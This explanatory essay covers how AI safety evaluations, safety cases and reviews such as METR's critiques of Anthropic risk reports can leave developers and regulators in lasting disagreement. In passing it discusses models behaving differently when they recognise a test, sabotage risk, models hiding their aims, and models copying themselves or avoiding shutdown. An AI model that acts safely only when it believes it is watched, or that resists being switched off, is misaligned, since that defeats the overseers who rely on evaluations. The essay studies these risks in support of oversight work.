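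Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes how to find the internal activity associated with recognising a test and strengthen or weaken it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* used the same method and found that awareness significantly affected safety behaviour and that the effect differed between models, so each new model needs its own experiment. If Anthropic weakened this activity in Mythos 5.1 and reran AISI's exercises, an attack rate near 60% would point to awareness, and one that stayed near zero would point to training. The intervention would have to leave the model's other abilities intact, because a model too confused to attack would also have a rate near zero.

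Another approach is to build tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work. Ivanov has built alignment tests meant to match real usage data, and doesn't mind if models also suspect a test during real use, so long as they can't tell tests from real use. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of specific tests from the text that models learn from. This may not be enough, since models' awareness of being tested can also grow during later training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which this awareness rose even though researchers had removed every example that mentioned a test.

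Anthropic could test its explanation most directly by training two versions of a model, one with the newer alignment training and one without, and comparing them on exercises that both recognise as tests equally often. AISI can't run that experiment without Anthropic's help.

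## Whether more evidence and debate bring readers together

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, a developer and a regulator who keep seeing the same test results will eventually agree, however far apart they start. These conditions are stricter than they look, and disputes about dangerous capabilities often fail to meet them.

### When shared data bring agreement

Suppose a developer puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 5% and a regulator puts it at 50%. Both are sure that a dangerous model would pass a test on 70% of runs and a harmless model would pass on 30%. Each pass multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. If the model passes 12 of 20 runs, the eight failures cancel eight of the passes, and the other four passes multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30.

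| Runs | Passes | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 12 | 61% | 97% |
| 100 | 60 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

After 100 runs their starting points hardly matter. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved, much more generally, that if two people agree about which events have zero probability, their predictions about future data will converge as they observe more. Economists often use results like this to justify assuming that people share a prior, since a long common experience should have given them one.

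Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) show in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that the two readers can both expect to learn the truth and to agree, even if they disagree about the pass rates. This holds if each is certain of their own pass rates, and these are above one half for dangerous models and equally far below it for harmless ones. For example, one reader could expect dangerous models to pass 70% of the time and the other 90%.

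But this certainty is odd. Both readers expected a dangerous model to pass 70% of its runs and a safe one to pass 30%, and the model in the table passed 60%. Over 100 runs, chance could explain the shortfall from 70%. Over 10,000 runs, 60% would be about 22 standard errors below 70%. Both readers would still conclude that the model was dangerous, because 60% is closer to 70% than to 30%, and they would never consider that they had misjudged the test.

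### Why endless results may not settle the question

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore assume that readers are unsure how the results relate to the truth. For example, nobody may know whether a test is hard or easy.

| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model passes | 60% | 90% |
| Harmless model passes | 20% | 60% |

Suppose testers run a model enough times that everyone agrees its pass rate is 60%. The model could be dangerous and the test hard, or the model could be harmless and the test easy. More runs can't show which is true, because both would produce the same pass rate.

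A reader's conclusion depends on what they already thought of the test. Suppose the developer and the regulator both start with a 30% probability that the model is dangerous, or odds of 3/7. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the test is hard, so a 60% pass rate is four times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The regulator's odds rise to 12/7, a probability of 63%. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the test is easy, so the same pass rate is a quarter as probable if the model is dangerous. The developer's odds fall to 3/28, a probability of 10%.

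Both estimates settle quickly. If the model passes six of its first ten runs, the regulator's estimate is already 61% and the developer's is 11%. Ten million more runs would raise one estimate by two points and lower the other by about one.

In the general version, a reader may consider every pass rate possible for both kinds of model. Write *D*(p) for how much weight the reader initially gives to the idea that a dangerous model passes at rate *p*, and *H*(p) for the same thing with a harmless model. (Strictly, these are probability densities.) For a dangerous model, the probability of a particular sequence with *r* passes in *n* runs is the average of

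pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

over all possible rates, weighted by *D*(p). As *n* grows, this expression becomes negligible everywhere except very close to the observed rate, *r* ÷ *n*. Only the weight that the reader gave to that one rate still matters. The same happens for a harmless model, and the rest of the expression cancels when the reader divides one probability by the other. If the observed rate settles at *ρ*, the result is:

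limiting odds of danger = prior odds × D(ρ) ÷ H(ρ)

The formula no longer includes the number of runs. The likelihood ratio therefore stays finite however much data the reader sees, and the prior always affects the conclusion. If the developer started at 5%, the regulator started at 50%, and both thought the test was equally likely to be hard or easy, a 60% pass rate would leave them at 5% and 50% permanently, even though they agreed completely about the test.

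None of this contradicts Blackwell and Dubins. Both readers end up predicting that the model will pass 60% of future runs. But that prediction is no use to them, because they need to know whether the model is dangerous.

A result can also be so strong that readers doubt the measurement. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), a later version of the work, gives the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty or were picking up something in the local geology. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a model pass every run of a very hard test may wonder whether the answers have leaked.

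### How certain readers have to be

The two readers agree again if they can rule out any overlap between the possible pass rates of dangerous and harmless models. They can be unsure of the exact rates, as long as both are certain that dangerous models pass more than half the time and harmless ones less than half. Any pass rate other than exactly one half then fits only one kind of model.

Few people could be certain how to interpret a test of dangerous capabilities. Acemoglu and colleagues found that near certainty can be enough for more evidence to bring readers together, depending on how they treat surprising results.

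Suppose a reader is nearly sure that dangerous models pass 80% of the time and harmless ones 20%, and the observed rate is 60%. That is 20 points from the first figure and 40 from the second. If the reader's uncertainty about each figure is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 60% rate is about 400 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the ratio is about 26 billion. The more confident the reader is in their figures, the more firmly they conclude that the model is dangerous, which is also what a completely certain reader would conclude.

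But the probability a reader gives to a pass rate might fall more slowly with its distance from the rate they expected, say with the cube of that distance. A rate twice as far away is then only eight (2³) times less probable, however confident the reader is. Such a reader takes the 60% mostly as a sign that they misunderstood the test, and learns little about the model. A reader who had expected dangerous models to pass 60% of the time becomes convinced that the model is dangerous. Each could have predicted beforehand that they themselves would learn the truth and that the other would not.

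In the 2016 paper, readers who are nearly certain about the test can come very close to agreeing and stay there for a long time before drifting apart again. They interpret the coarse information in the first results in much the same way, but later they start to draw on finer details of the pass rate, where their assumptions differ. A developer and a regulator who agree after a few rounds of testing may therefore still disagree about the test.

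### What people do with mixed evidence

In the best-known experiment on this question, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had 48 students read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted. After reading about both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed. The evidence that their views moved apart is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on the students' own reports of how far they had moved.

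Something similar can happen outside the laboratory. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2009) cites surveys that tracked opinion during O.J. Simpson's murder trial, which much of the United States followed.

| Stage of the trial | White respondents who thought Simpson guilty or probably guilty | Black respondents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury selection | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| End of closing arguments | 70% | 12% | 58 points |
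| After the verdict | 63% | 15% | 48 points |

The gap between the two groups widened by 14 points during months of testimony. Both groups became more inclined to believe the defendant was guilty, though, so they didn't move in opposite directions. Respondents may also have followed different coverage.

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that two people who update correctly can move in opposite directions on the same evidence if they start with different views about something else that affects the evidence besides the hypothesis. The quality of a study can be such a factor. A student with good reasons to think that the death penalty deters murder also has some reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite. In the 60% example, the readers had different views about the difficulty of the test, so one went from 30% to 63% and the other from 30% to 10%, and neither made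 a mistake.

In a 2012 experiment by James Andreoni and Tymofiy Mylovanov, participants kept disagreeing even after they knew about the disagreement and had enough information to resolve it. They gave proper weight to information they received directly, but discounted information they had to infer from other participants' choices. They seem to have been too sceptical of other people's judgement. If developers and regulators behave the same way, showing the other side the evaluation transcripts should do more to reduce disagreement than sharing conclusions drawn from them.

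### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In the most thorough attempt to argue out a disagreement about AI, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute published the study in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field.

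This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

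Each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The two sides also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

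#### How each side would read an evaluator's finding

The participants looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, should bring their views closer together. The best one they found was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude from a dangerous capability evaluation, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

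| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator reports this | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| Risk if an evaluator reports it | 1% | 25% |
| Risk if no evaluator does | 0.1% | 22.8% |

The medians in a column may come from different people, but they suggest that the two groups would interpret the same finding very differently. It would raise the sceptics' odds of catastrophe about tenfold but leave the concerned group's unchanged, partly because the concerned group's members disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had assumed, while others would be reassured that evaluators could catch such abilities in time. One sceptic wasn't alarmed either, pointing out that a model might only just have the abilities and that the finding would push people to strengthen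 their safeguards.

Answering even this question would do little to end the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues examined all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the pair with the median result, the participants started 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would close the gap by only about one point on average. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic barely more. The gap would narrow only if evaluators found nothing and the concerned participant became less worried.

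For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would adjust their views if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would do so if well-known alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would not adjust at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds. An evaluator's report may therefore persuade only those who already trust that evaluator.

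The group was small, its members were chosen because they disagreed, and they were debating what AI would do over the rest of the century. Whether a particular model can help someone break into a network is a narrower question that can be answered sooner. The result therefore applies better to disputes over what AI will eventually do than to disputes over a single test.

#### What other forecasting rounds found

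The collaboration followed a larger 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated several threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, neither side had substantially changed the other's views.

The tournament also included short-term questions, so its organisers could later check whose forecasts had been better. If one group had clearly done better, the other would have had a reason to defer to it. But superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The two groups had also often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction,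 and the outcomes they agreed on could not show which group understood the danger better.

A newer panel may give a clearer picture because its members answer the same questions more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public updated forecasts the panel first made in the summer of 2025. Further repeats over several years should show whether people's forecasts converge as they see the same progress in AI.

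Scholars in adversarial collaborations in other fields report more changes of belief. In the survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, a kind of progress that can't be measured by a single probability.

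### What a bare conclusion leaves out

Debate can also fail because people exchange conclusions without the reasons behind them. Sethi and Yildiz model a group in which everyone has a prior estimate and one piece of private evidence. Each person honestly announces an estimate that combines the two, hears everyone else's, and announces a revised one. They can repeat this for as many rounds as they like.

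Suppose a regulator rates a model's danger at 60 out of 100, giving equal weight to its prior and its evidence. It may have started at 40 and seen evidence pointing to 80, or started at 80 and seen evidence pointing to 40. A developer who doesn't know the regulator's prior can't tell whether the evidence is alarming or reassuring. Sethi and Yildiz find that if people's priors are unrelated, later rounds of discussion add nothing, so some evidence stays hidden however long the discussion lasts. In a large group, where each person holds only a small part of the evidence, people disagree about as much at the end as they did at the start.

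If priors are related, all the evidence does eventually become known, because people's reactions to others' estimates gradually reveal where they started. But few real negotiators have the statistical skill this takes. It would be much easier for the regulator to say "we started at 40". A developer can learn very little from officials who announce that a model is dangerous but keep both their evidence and their starting point secret.

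### When each side should expect to win the other over

New evidence is much more likely to bring readers together if they disagree about the model but agree about the test. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that each side should then expect new information to bring the other closer to its own view, and more informative tests to bring it closer still.

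Suppose a developer puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 10% and a regulator puts it at 50%. They agree that a dangerous model has a 90% chance of passing a test and a harmless one a 10% chance. If the model passes, the developer's estimate would rise to 50% and the regulator's to 90%. If it fails, their estimates would fall to about 1% and 10%.

The regulator thinks a pass and a failure are equally likely, so it expects the developer's estimate to rise, on average, from 10% to about 26%. The developer puts the chance of a pass at 18%, so it expects the regulator's estimate to fall, on average, from 50% to about 24%. They can't both be right about where the other will end up. Both should still want to run the test, and both expect it to reduce their disagreement, because a pass would leave them 40 points apart, as they were before, and a failure would leave them 9 points apart.

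A single result can still widen the gap between two such readers, but if their estimates move in opposite directions, they disagree about the test. The same is true of readers who started with the same estimate. If, before further testing, a developer expects the results to move the regulator away from the developer's view, then the developer either disagrees with the regulator about the test or doubts that the regulator will read the results fairly.

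New results have narrowed some AI disputes, particularly in cybersecurity. Glazunov and Brand settled what GPT-4 Turbo could do on Meta's hacking tests by giving it better tools. Anyone who dismissed The Last Ones because it has a planted route needed another objection once models had solved Zero Energy, which has no planted route. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026 made it harder to argue that such abilities mattered only in tests. Each piece of evidence addressed a particular doubt about what the original result meant, rather than repeating the original test.

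### Testing the test

More runs of the same test help if the two sides disagree about random error. If one side thinks a model's three successes in five attempts were luck, another 50 attempts should settle it. If the two sides disagree about bias, extra runs can move their conclusions further apart, as in the example based on Kandel and Pearson's model.

A second test may not help either. The developer at 10% and the regulator at 63% disagree about whether the first test is hard or easy. If each holds the same opinion about the second test's difficulty, and the model again passes 60% of the time, the regulator's estimate rises to 87% and the developer's falls to 3%. A rate of 20% or 90% would have settled the matter, because only one kind of model can produce each of those rates, but the testers can't count on getting such a result.

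The developer and the regulator would do better to find out how hard the first test is. Suppose they give it to a reference model that both accept is harmless and that should pass 20% of runs if the test is hard and 60% if it is easy. The model passes two runs out of ten. That result is about 28 times as probable if the test is hard, so the developer's estimate for the new model rises from 10% to 75% and the regulator's from 63% to 98%. Four passes in 20 runs would take both estimates above 98%, a level of agreement that even ten million runs on the new model could not produce.

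Evidence about a test can take other forms. In the virology example, the developer and the regulator make different assumptions about how much a model that does well on written questions helps a novice in the laboratory. Active Site's laboratory trial is weak evidence, but it bears on that assumption in a way that another thousand virology questions would not.

Evidence works best when it addresses a person's particular reason for doubting. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which an AI model presented evidence against believers' own reasons for accepting a conspiracy theory, and these conversations durably lowered their belief. An official who thinks a developer's testers gave up too early needs to see what happened when someone else tried harder, and will learn little from a larger set of questions.

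It is hard to find a reference model that both sides accept. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 in roughly this way to judge that the Virology Capabilities Test was saturated. But Brent and McKelvey thought that even some models from 2024 were dangerous, so they would have no reason to accept Sonnet 3.7 as a harmless comparison. A much older and weaker model would be easier to agree on, but it might fail an easy test as badly as a hard one.

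## Writing a safety case that shows where readers disagree

A developer and a regulator have to find the assumption that divides them before they can check it. A list of test scores is little help because it leaves out the reasoning that leads from the scores to the decision. A conclusion given without its reasoning is no better, because a reader who doubts it has no particular step to object to. For example, Meta wrote in 2024 that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from its model Llama 3.1 405B. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that nobody can tell from this statement whether the model's safeguards were on during the tests.

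A safety case sets out the steps from evidence to a conclusion about safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to keep a case up to date until the system is retired. In the usual notation, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model can't help a beginner attack a power station". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or how several smaller claims together support a larger one. Most arguments also need a side-claim, for example that the test resembles a real attack.

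A defeater is a stated reason why one of these steps might fail. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*).

### A template for a cyber safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It splits that claim into one about known kinds of attack and one about new kinds. A developer can't test a model on an attack nobody has thought of, so for new kinds it has to show that it would notice them after release and could take the model offline quickly. For known kinds, the argument ultimately rests on a test result.

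| Step | Claim | Side-claim | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a way the model could cause harm | The model can't make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The developer has considered the right attackers, methods and targets | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Choose tasks to stand in for it | The model can't beat an apprentice's score on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string | The exercises and the pass mark predict real ability | Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly |
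| Run the test | The model scored no higher than the apprentice | The testers brought out its best performance | Attackers may have better tools or training data than the testers |

Goemans and colleagues let the developer concentrate on the "easiest" kinds of harm, which need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere. Readers could dispute this, because a model could save an expert days of work even if it can't turn a beginner into an apprentice.

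The strongest models of late 2026 complete whole cyber ranges, so developers can no longer argue that these models lack dangerous cyber capabilities. They have to argue instead that safeguards prevent attackers from using those capabilities, which depends on further claims about how the company runs its safeguards. Those claims can turn out to be false without changing any test score. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in bioweapon filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

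Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People arguing that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and Leveson would rather they looked for ways it is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and propose giving them opponents, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, then outside it. These opponents look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might fail. In one case Barrett and colleagues cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident. But opponents can't do much if they see only the evidence the developer presents, so they also need access to the model and the test transcripts.

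### Adding the missing likelihoods

The template lists possible problems but not how much each one matters. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually attach a probability to each claim. That would help, but each probability would be a posterior, reflecting the reader's prior as well as the evidence.

A more useful number is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim were false. For each important piece of evidence, whoever writes the safety case can state this number and the assumption behind it, and leave space for an auditor and a regulator to add their own. To estimate it, the writer has to imagine that the model is dangerous and work out how the tests would go, which partly answers Leveson's objection. If all three enter their numbers before the tests, none of them can choose an interpretation to suit the result.

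Suppose a developer claims that its model can't make a non-expert as good as an apprentice. The model counts as dangerous if this claim is false. The developer has three pieces of evidence. The model scored low on capture-the-flag exercises, non-experts in a trial did no better with it than without it, and a team of experts failed to get it through a mock network. All three readers initially put the probability that the model is dangerous at one in three, and all would restrict it if they put that probability above 4%. They agree that each result had a 90% probability if the model is harmless, but disagree about how probable each result was if the model is dangerous.

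| Evidence | Main assumption | Developer | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score on the exercises | The testers brought out the model's best performance | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| No benefit in the trial | The trial was large enough to detect one | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Experts failed on the mock network | They tried as hard as real attackers would | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| **Probability of danger, multiplying the ratios** | | **0.8%** | **3.2%** | **7.6%** |

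The developer's odds, for example, are 1/2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.3/0.9 × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.008. The developer and the auditor would release the model, and the regulator would restrict it.

The regulator's combined likelihood ratio is ten times the developer's. Disagreement over the low score contributes a factor of 6 to this gap, disagreement over the trial 1.33, and disagreement over the expert team 1.25. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the gap are calculated with logarithms, and the low score accounts for log 6 ÷ log 10, or 78%. If the regulator accepted the developer's figure for the low score, its estimate would fall to 1.4% and it would release the model. If it instead accepted the developer's figures for the other two results, its estimate would be 4.7% and it would still restrict the model.

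The two sides could therefore argue for months about the size of the trial without settling their disagreement. They would do better to have an outside team try to get a higher score, as Glazunov and Brand did with Meta's hacking tests.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the testers and the expert team used the same agent software, the program that lets the model run commands and see their output. If that software was too crude to bring out the model's ability, a dangerous model would have failed both times for the same reason.

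Write *s* for the probability that the software hid the model's ability. Write *a* and *c* for the probabilities that a dangerous model would fail the exercises and the mock network even with good software. Then:

P(both failures, if dangerous) = s + (1 − s) × a × c

The auditor puts *s* at 25%, *a* at 6.7% and *c* at 20%, which gives the table's 30% and 40% for each result alone. But the probability of both failures is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.067 × 0.2 = 26%, not the 12% that comes from multiplying 30% by 40%. The correction hardly matters for a harmless model, because it nearly always fails anyway.

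Once the auditor knows about the low score, the experts' chance of failing is 87% if the model is dangerous and 90% if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so their failure is almost worthless as evidence. The auditor's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous is therefore 6.6% instead of 3.2%, and the auditor, who had sided with the developer, should now side with the regulator.

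If the developer puts *s* at 5% and the regulator puts it at 50%, the same correction raises their estimates to 1.4% and 12%. It also makes it clearer that most of their disagreement is about one piece of software. If the regulator accepted the developer's 5% and changed nothing else, its estimate would fall below 2%.

Barrett and colleagues give a general rule for how much a second result adds to confidence in a claim:

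new confidence ÷ old confidence = P(second result, given the first and that the claim is true) ÷ P(second result, given the first)

The second result adds the most support for a claim when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. The low score alone makes the auditor 85.7% confident that the model is safe, and the experts' failure raises this only to 86.2%. If the experts had built their own software, making the two results independent, the same failure would have raised it to 93%.

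Readers of real safety cases have to make this correction without figures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". They include an alignment audit, trial use inside the company, monitoring of the training data and experience with earlier models. A model that could hide its aims might look harmless in several of these at once. Anthropic assessed that ability separately, so readers can find the assumption these sources share, but they can't tell how much the case would weaken if that assumption were wrong. Anthropic also gave its experience with earlier models less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than previous releases, but it didn't say how much less.

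### Whether the numbers are false precision

Many safety engineers distrust numbers like these. In one set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and only one had a positive view. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who found that such methods sometimes give implausible results and that their proponents rarely test them. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical risk threshold because it would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that nobody can yet reach.

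Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of the cyber template anyway. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users first check that the argument is valid and the evidence strong enough, then look for defeaters, and finally decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts. They calculate probabilities only after the argument has passed the logical checks.

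The part they examined was a claim that the developer could take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This allowed one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and did the same for the side-claims. Multiplying everything gave 20% confidence in the whole. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 100%, gave zero. The argument had seven parts, so if each has the same probability *p*, 95% confidence in the whole requires:

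p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 99.3%

Few people could be 99.3% sure that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. A complete safety case would have many more parts, and for a catastrophic risk even 95% confidence may be too low.

The multiplication is also misleading, though, because it treats the claims as independent when the same staff and budget may support all three activities. A more thorough case can also score lower, because every uncertain claim added reduces the total, even if it only states something a vaguer case would have left unsaid. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and find weak points, and attach little significance to the absolute values.

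Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more reproducible source of probabilities. They had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model play experts in different fields, see a summary of each other's estimates and revise their own. The panel gave seven of the template's eight defeaters between a 62% and a 73% chance of being true, and repeated runs gave similar answers. But 50 copies of one model share the same mistakes, so treating their agreement as independent support again counts the same evidence twice.

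The likelihood sheet can be much less precise if its purpose is to locate a disagreement. Suppose the regulator can say only that a dangerous model would have scored low somewhere between 40% and 80% of the time. That is still four to eight times the developer's figure, and no other row of the table shows a gap nearly as large. The regulator's final estimate would lie between 5% and 10%, so its decision would not change. If readers gave overlapping ranges in every row, they would have little reason to think that likelihoods explain their dispute, and should compare their priors and action thresholds instead.

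### What developers report about their tests

An auditor needs to know how the developer ran the test to enter a sensible likelihood. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether there was notable disagreement about the interpretation. They should also describe the questions, the scoring, the elicitation and the human scores used for comparison. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body that vouches for them.

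Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard, which came out later. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. All three graders had helped to write the standard, though they invited the companies to challenge the grades. The reports are also old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving.

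One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 appeared to be no better than o1 at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

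STREAM covers only how well developers report their tests, so a developer could meet every criterion and still run a poor test or draw the wrong conclusion. The criteria also don't include the probability of the result if the model were dangerous, although a developer that says what would have changed its mind has done much of the work needed to estimate that probability.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to standardise the whole safety case. It classifies the kinds of claim, argument and evidence that AI safety cases use, and offers reusable templates for common problems, such as judging marginal risk or updating a case when the model changes. It also proposes three tools: a builder for developers, a validator for regulators or accredited auditors, and a registry of approved cases for overseers to compare. If the registry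 also recorded each reader's likelihoods, researchers could later check whose had been more accurate.

Standard forms also make it easier to write a safety case without thinking. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had treated the safety case largely as paperwork and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. A validator that checks a case for completeness and consistency could miss the same kind of failure, so someone also has to check whether the reasoning is sound.

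### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are among the closest things to a full safety case that any AI developer has published. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For later reports, METR went through the main claims one by one and judged the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it agreed with the claim.

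The report on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that could contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had considered eight ways sabotage might happen. METR agreed that five contributed little risk and mostly agreed with Anthropic about the other three. Its two major objections were that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do unaided.

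Private correspondence settled some of METR's smaller doubts. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. METR was less concerned after learning that people had checked those by hand. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the reported score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A likelihood sheet that treated each experiment separately would leave out that second effect.

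The disagreement was sharper over whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, which might dangerously speed up AI development. The verdicts below come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to doing so | Significant issues | Agree |
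| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agree |

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 2% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so the survey could hardly distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one. Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not contact those who had given reassuring answers. METR had no evidence that Anthropic had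 pressed anyone to change their answer, but thought the practice could bias the results.

In Barrett and colleagues' terms, these are undermining defeaters because they cast doubt on the evidence. METR also raised an undercutting defeater, which would stand even if Anthropic's survey had been perfect. Even if Opus 4.6 couldn't replace researchers entirely, a model that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still greatly accelerate AI development.

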